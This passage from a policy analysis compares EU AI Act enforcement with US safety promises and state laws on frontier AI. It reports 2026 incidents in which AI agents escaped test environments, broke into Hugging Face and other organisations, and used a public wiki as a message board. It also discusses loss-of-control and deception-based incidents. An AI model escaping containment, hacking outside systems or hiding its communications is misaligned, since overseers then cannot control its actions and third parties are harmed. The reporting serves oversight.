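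Article 55 leaves practical questions open, such as how many tests are enough, who should run them, and after how many days a delay becomes undue. Article 56 passes such questions to codes of practice, which the AI Office must encourage and help to draw up.

Companies had a reason to help finish the code, because the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. This resembles the warnings Wu defended, except that legislators wrote it into the statute. The Commission may also approve a code by formal act and give it "general validity" across the EU, though it is unclear what that would mean for a company that has not signed. So far it has taken the smaller step of confirming, with the AI Board, which represents the member states, that the code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The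 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### What a signature is worth

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on the code to show that it complies until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. The code still protects them less than a harmonised standard would, because a company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply and the Commission has to prove otherwise. A signatory only has an accepted way of making its case, and the AI Office can still conclude that it applied the code badly or overlooked a risk.

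A provider that doesn't sign the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested doing this through a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the code. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission also warned non-signatories in these guidelines to expect more requests for information and to give more detail in reply.

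The code therefore also affects companies that reject it, because officials will probably compare their explanations with it. Non-signatories can still comply through different measures, since the legal test is whether those measures fulfil the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes a slightly stricter expectation in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, officials are measuring non-signatories against the chapters as well as the Act.

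Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that has infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The same ceiling applies to companies that fail to answer a request for information or refuse access to a model, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also describes it this way. Christoph instead gives a ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures, contrary to Article 101.

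When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company has made in a code of practice. The Act does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that reported an incident a few days late, but had otherwise followed the code carefully, could ask for a smaller fine because of its record. A signatory that took five weeks to report would be in a worse position, because it had promised to meet a specific deadline and could hardly claim not to know what prompt reporting meant. A broken commitment might also help the Commission show intent or negligence, which it must do before it can fine a company. The Commission could not fine either signatory for breaching the code alone.

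### The three chapters

Separate groups of experts wrote the code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters address the duties in Article 53, so they are relevant to every provider. The transparency chapter includes a standard form that providers can use to record what the Act requires them to document. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise to collect only content that they can lawfully access and to respect the machine-readable signals that website owners use to opt out of data mining. They also promise to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright and to give rights holders a way to complain.

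The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models fall under Article 55. Its ten commitments cover a model from development until after release.

A signatory writes a safety framework, its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The signatory defines tiers of risk, decides which safeguards a model in each tier needs, and estimates when its models will reach a tier that none of them has reached. It sends the framework to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it and has to review it at least once a year.

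**Risk assessment.** Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it works out how the harm could occur, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, and compares the result with its risk tiers. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards until the risk falls.

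The company must test the model with state-of-the-art methods and give its testers enough time, computing power and access to find out what the model can do. In most cases it must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on that question and published a European Commission report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The company then sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable.

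**Incident reports.** The code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
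| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A safety framework is of little use if nobody in the company is responsible for applying it. Commitment 8 of the code requires each signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and independently checking that the risk management works. The signatory must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a culture that lets them take a balanced view of risk.

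The wording of Commitment 8 was still unclear enough that the European Commission published a separate study of it on 28 October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, by its ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose, and ends with a checklist for companies. Developers now have the Act, the code, the study and its checklist to read on this subject, but only the Act is binding.

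The code is much more precise about procedure than about how much risk is acceptable. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks to accept, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. The audits of the disinformation code have a similar weakness, because platforms supply the benchmarks used to judge their compliance. Two developers could follow every step of the safety chapter and reach opposite decisions about releasing equally dangerous models. The AI Office could still challenge the laxer developer under Article 55, but it would have to argue about the risk itself, on which the code is least specific.

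### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole code. They include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic, and European developers such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The others are ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The signatories include the makers of the strongest public models, but none of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

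xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. When it announced its decision in July 2025, the company called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Parts of the safety chapter do go further than the text of Article 55. For example, the article requires adversarial testing, and under the Act's recitals independent outside testing may be appropriate, but the code makes outside testing the norm. However, a company that doesn't sign faces the same vague duty with less idea of how the Commission will interpret it. Meta has accepted that uncertainty in return for the freedom to design its own measures.

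### A year of duties without penalties

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

During that year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers share information and officials press them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says they would continue after August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission also planned to use warnings from a panel of independent scientists to follow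 developments during the gap.

The approaching date gave officials leverage. In spring 2026, the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's newly announced model Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would make sure to get access, if needed, once the AI Office had its powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. Neither the companies nor the Commission has explained how much the new powers influenced this, and OpenAI had already given the Commission access to a model before August.

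Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself or through experts (Article 92), and require a provider to reduce risks or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). A provider that fails to comply at any of these stages can be fined under Article 101. Before ordering measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, whereas commitments in the code cannot become enforceable in their own right.

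### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's new AI Act enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the agent ran on two OpenAI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies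 by 31 July.

More cases came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and researchers published an account of an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. If the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had promised in the code to report it within five days. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it.

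On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could recall models. Officials were in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so his remarks also put pressure on the two companies. Concerns about jawboning are somewhat eased because the power Regnier mentioned exists in a published statute, and a company could go to court if the Commission used it.

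### The first formal requests

News reports give different dates and numbers for the Commission's first formal requests for information. Mätzler dates them to Monday 24 August. This is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said two days later that the Commission had used its powers for the first time "this week".

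The reported numbers of recipients differ because the Commission asked about two subjects. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv explains that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, mainly because they had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. A smaller group, whose size the Commission has not disclosed, had to answer questions about safety, including protection against theft of the model by people or by AI, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how models are used after release. Mätzler likewise mentions additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

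OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had just broken into other organisations' systems, were probably not among the August recipients. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Regnier later gave much the same explanation and would not say whether either company had received a request. Christoph had considered a different approach in May, when he wrote that sending requests to all of the code's signatories would establish routine supervision and expose gaps early.

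This changed on 9 October, when the Commission demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Also on 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

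The October request shows how the AI Office moves from talks to compulsion. In a voluntary dialogue, a company can decline to send more information even if officials are dissatisfied. Once it receives a formal request, it can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. According to Euractiv, if a company did not answer at all, the Commission would first send a second request and could fine the company only if it ignored that too.

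Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published on 24 November, summarises a report that the Commission had asked the two companies for additional information about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had since changed, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This may have been a further round of requests or a fuller account of the October round. The newest reports are from early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

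### Whether the Act covers a laboratory test

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers raised this point in October, because the break-ins happened during tests. On a strict reading, a developer could run a dangerous experiment badly and have no obligations to the AI Office until it released the model.

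People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's case would also be stronger if the models involved were already available in the EU, because a company can hardly claim that a model it is selling is still in pre-market development. The case would be harder to make if the incidents involved a different, unreleased version.

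The code is broader on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed its safety chapter, in which signatories promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. A court might decide that the statute does not cover development, in which case no binding duty would support that part of the promise. If the court instead found the statute ambiguous, the Commission could cite the code as evidence that the industry understood the duty to cover development. The companies would reply that they had volunteered to do more than the law required, and signatories might then become more careful about what they promise.

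In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the code, with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as the computing power used in training. The summer's events support this point, since most of what the public knows about what happened in the two companies' tests comes from the companies.

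### Marking AI-generated content

The EU followed the same order with AI-generated content, for which legislators wrote the duty and a voluntary code then described how to meet it. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the work between the companies that provide AI systems and the people or organisations that use them professionally:

- A provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
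- A provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- A professional user who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Wilson Sonsini, so the marking duty now covers old and new systems.

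The Commission has endorsed the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content as an adequate way to meet the marking and labelling duties. A company that does not sign it may use other methods but should be able to explain and document how they satisfy Article 50. More than 180 organisations had signed by early August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Far fewer have signed the code for general-purpose models, probably because far fewer companies develop large models than offer or use tools that generate content. The Commission has also designed three optional icons for visible labels, one for any involvement of AI, one for content that AI made entirely and one for human work that AI has partly changed.

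Article 50 requires Google to mark a picture that Gemini makes for a single user, because Google provides the system, whether or not it also hosts other people's posts. India's rules leave open whether Google must label such a picture. The EU duty also covers text, which India left out. However, India requires large platforms to check what users upload, and Article 50 does not. Under Article 50, a private person who makes a deepfake for purely personal purposes does not have to label it.

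The exceptions may be hard to apply. The duty on deepfakes is lighter when they are part of an evidently satirical or artistic work, but Joe McNamee of the research group EU DisinfoLab told Soares that a post that is plainly satire in one place can stop being so when somebody reposts it elsewhere. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface objected that a label does not tell people whether the content is accurate, and that chatbots can persuade people who know they are talking to a machine. A better code could not remove these limits, because they come from the duty itself.

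The AI Office enforces Article 50 when the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other cases, so a small firm that builds an image generator on someone else's model could face a regulator in any of the 27 member states. The code gives those regulators a common benchmark, which the short text of Article 50 does not provide.

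## US safety promises and the laws that followed

The EU wrote its duties for AI developers into a statute and then had experts draft a code. In the United States, the promises came before the laws. AI companies have made public safety promises to two presidents since 2023, and state laws have since required several of the same things. No statute backs the newest promises, so the law against deceiving consumers matters more for them.

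### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave President Joe Biden a set of voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models before release, partly with outside experts;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
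3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example by watermarking;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and the uses they suit;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

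The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The text set no penalty for breaking a promise and named nobody to check compliance. It was also vague. For example, companies promised testing by outside experts without saying how many experts would be involved, how long they would have, or what result would stop a release.

The companies and the White House both treated the commitments as a stopgap. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said the administration was already drafting an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation.

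### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but it also required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government, as the law firm Akin's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* explains. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department settled on a definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data.

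Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress wrote the law for wartime supply, not for supervising software, but no company took that objection to court.

The administration said in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that the order "built on the voluntary commitments", but the order made only part of them binding. Companies had promised to test their models, and the order required them to report the results of any tests they had run, but not to run any.

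The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists it as defunct.

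The reporting duty is the clearest case of a binding obligation being undone. It had a legal basis and a criminal penalty, but it lasted only about a year because one president had created it and the next could revoke it with a signature. A final regulation would have taken longer to withdraw, and repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. The companies' original promises survived the revocation but remained voluntary. The Defense Production Act also remained in force, so in 2026 the defence secretary could threaten to use it against Anthropic for the opposite purpose, to remove safety restrictions.

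### California's SB 53

California's legislature tried to regulate the most capable models in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report put most weight on transparency. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

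SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The framework must cover the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards,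 use of outside assessors and protection of model weights, as well as the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

The developer must also follow its own framework. If the framework says that outside biologists will test every new model, and the company releases one without that test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. Before 2026, this would have been a broken promise with no such penalty.

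The weakness of SB 53 is that the company chooses what to promise. The act sets no minimum level of safety, and a company can delete the sentence about biologists before its next release if it publishes and explains the change. A precise framework also gives the attorney general more to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise less. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the act raises obligation sharply but leaves much of the precision to the company.

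Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. Large developers must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months.

**Incidents.** A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic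 risk. OpenAI's agent hurt nobody when it broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in in California only if it met the conditions for deception.

A developer may not punish employees who work on safety incidents for telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or forbid them from doing so. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

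Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of about $300 million for a single infringement of the EU's AI Act. SB 53 would therefore deter such a company mainly through publicity and the prospect of repeated violations.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. The legislature adopted the amendments in early 2026.

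| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main target | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | The same |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
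| Supervision | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None of its own |

The New York office may matter more than the higher fines. California's emergency officials receive documents alongside their other work, whereas New York's law creates staff to oversee these developers and report on them every year. The NRA sued Maria Vullo, a former head of their department, for putting informal pressure on insurers.

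### Whether the promises led to the laws

Several duties in SB 53 began as voluntary practices, though not all of these came from the White House commitments. The idea of publishing a safety framework came from the companies. According to the research group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, some companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and 16 agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

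| Duty in SB 53 | Earlier promise | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Seoul, 2024: publish a framework | Breaking it can bring a penalty |
| Publish a report with each new model | White House, 2023: publish capabilities and limits | The report is due by the day of release |
| Describe and maintain protection of unreleased weights | White House, 2023: invest in protecting them | The company must do what its framework describes |
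| Report incidents | White House, 2023: share information about risks | A named recipient and a deadline |
| Say how far outsiders tested the model | White House, 2023: have outsiders test it | Weaker, because the company need not use any |
| Protect whistleblowers | None | A new duty |

California put the promise to help users recognise AI-generated content into a separate statute, SB 942, which took effect in August 2026. SB 53 contains no duty that corresponds to the promises about research on bias or about society's greatest problems. Those promises would be hard to turn into rules.

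Shared wording supports a link. SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", exactly as Executive Order 14110 did. The phrase is too specific to be a coincidence. The threshold reached SB 53 through SB 1047, and so became California law after Trump had revoked the order. The commitments' phrase "unreleased model weights" also appears in SB 53, but it is common in the industry, so it is weaker evidence.

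Official references link voluntary promises to later law more clearly in the US than in India. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature wrote that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. METR's count supports this, as only 12 companies had published a framework when 20 had signed up to the Seoul commitments.

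California would probably have acted without the companies' promises, since its legislature had already passed SB 1047, a bill much stricter than anything the companies had volunteered. The promises more likely determined which bill became law. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators needed a text he would sign, and it was hard for companies to call a duty unworkable when they were already publishing the same documents. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Companies that make voluntary promises may hope to avoid regulation, but in California the promises may have helped the industry get a law it could accept.

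### Broken promises as deception

Even without a statute like SB 53, a broken promise can be illegal. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the test the agency has used since 1983, a practice is deceptive if:

1. the company makes a statement, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead;
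2. the statement would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably;
3. the statement is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC has often used this law to enforce privacy promises. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. The company settled, and a 2012 order barred it from misleading users again. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking that order. These two steps are typical because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order that carries penalties for the next one.

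AI safety promises fit this law less well. A company makes a false statement of fact if it says outside experts have tested its new model when they have not. But if it promises such testing and later changes its mind, the promise may have been sincere. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising it after abandoning it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was material. Security testing might matter to a hospital choosing a model, but many ordinary chatbot users have never heard of the White House commitments.

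SB 53 removes some of these obstacles in California. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. The attorney general does not have to prove that any consumer relied on the statement. The act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The FTC must also choose to bring a case. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the agency has since used the deception law against state regulation. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the commission warned in a proposed policy statement that companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers. A company could face federal enforcement for obeying a state law. This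 argument applies less to SB 53 and RAISE, which require documents and reports rather than particular model outputs.

### The NIST framework as a legal defence

Another American text hardened into binding obligations without anyone first promising to follow it. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is organised around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Congress had asked for a voluntary framework, so companies could follow all or part of it, or ignore it.

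Colorado gave the NIST framework legal weight in May 2024, in an act against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. A company that found and fixed a violation, for example through its own testing, could defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with the framework or an equivalent one. Companies were still free to ignore the framework, but those that followed neither it nor an equivalent would lose this defence. This is the benchmark route, which the EU also used to give its disinformation code legal weight.

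The Colorado defence never took effect. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and drops the requirement that companies run a risk-management programme.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans AI systems built for a few specific purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company avoids liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework.

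NIST wrote that profile because Executive Order 14110 required it. It published the final text in July 2024, six months before Trump revoked the order, and the profile now helps decide cases in Texas even though it has lost its original legal basis. Because the Texas law refers to the latest version, NIST can also change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. India's Draft Rule 3(4) would work similarly, but a company in Texas can rely on another recognised framework or defend itself in some other way.

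### Federal efforts to override state laws

State laws outlast a change of president, but Congress can override them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the FTC to prepare its statement on deception. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration asked Congress again in 2026 to override the states. In *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, Senator Brian Schatz's office announced a bill by six senators that would repeal the 2025 order.

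In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 into a federal statute and then bar states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would then follow one set of rules instead of several. The benefit to the public would depend on whether the federal rules were as strong as the state rules they replaced, and on whether states could still respond to new dangers.

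A draft that senators negotiated in September would have gone further than the state laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that it included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one version in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That resembles the duty in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. A coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to set binding standards and require independent audits, while letting states go beyond them.

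Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same as New York, and create a public register of large frontier developers. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm, so it would cover near misses that SB 53 mostly leaves out.

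### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, twenty months after revoking the order that built on Biden's commitments, Trump obtained his own set by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. An order he signed the same day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed Biden's commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

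The accord is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and that stop it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
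- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The 2023 commitments were mostly about testing a model before release. The accord borrows from corporate finance, where internal controls, auditors and audit committees act as checks on one another. Its emphasis on hacking follows that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and a similar one that Meta disclosed.

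The text gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and includes Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House then announced deadlines (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

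These dates made the accord more precise but no more binding. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet its deadline and still have no completed audit a year later.

### What enforces the accord

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, Mascellino reports, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses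 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute called the voluntary approach in many ways a positive step, with questions still open, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), which apparently discusses the same accord under another title.

Other laws could still give the accord some force. The FTC could treat a false statement about it as deceptive. If a company announced in January that an independent auditor was checking its controls but had not hired one, that would be a false statement of fact. It would be very hard to act against a company that only "aimed" to hold a board meeting and did not. Andrew Ferguson, who has chaired the FTC under Trump, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, so the government can hardly claim it did not know what the companies promised.

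SB 53 offers a more direct way to make the accord binding. The act already requires a large developer's framework to describe its internal governance and its use of outside assessors. If a company writes the accord's auditor and board committee into that framework, it must follow those commitments or face penalties in California, so a promise that the president called morally binding would become legally binding. The company can avoid this by leaving the accord out of its framework, and it can remove the accord later if it publicly explains the change.

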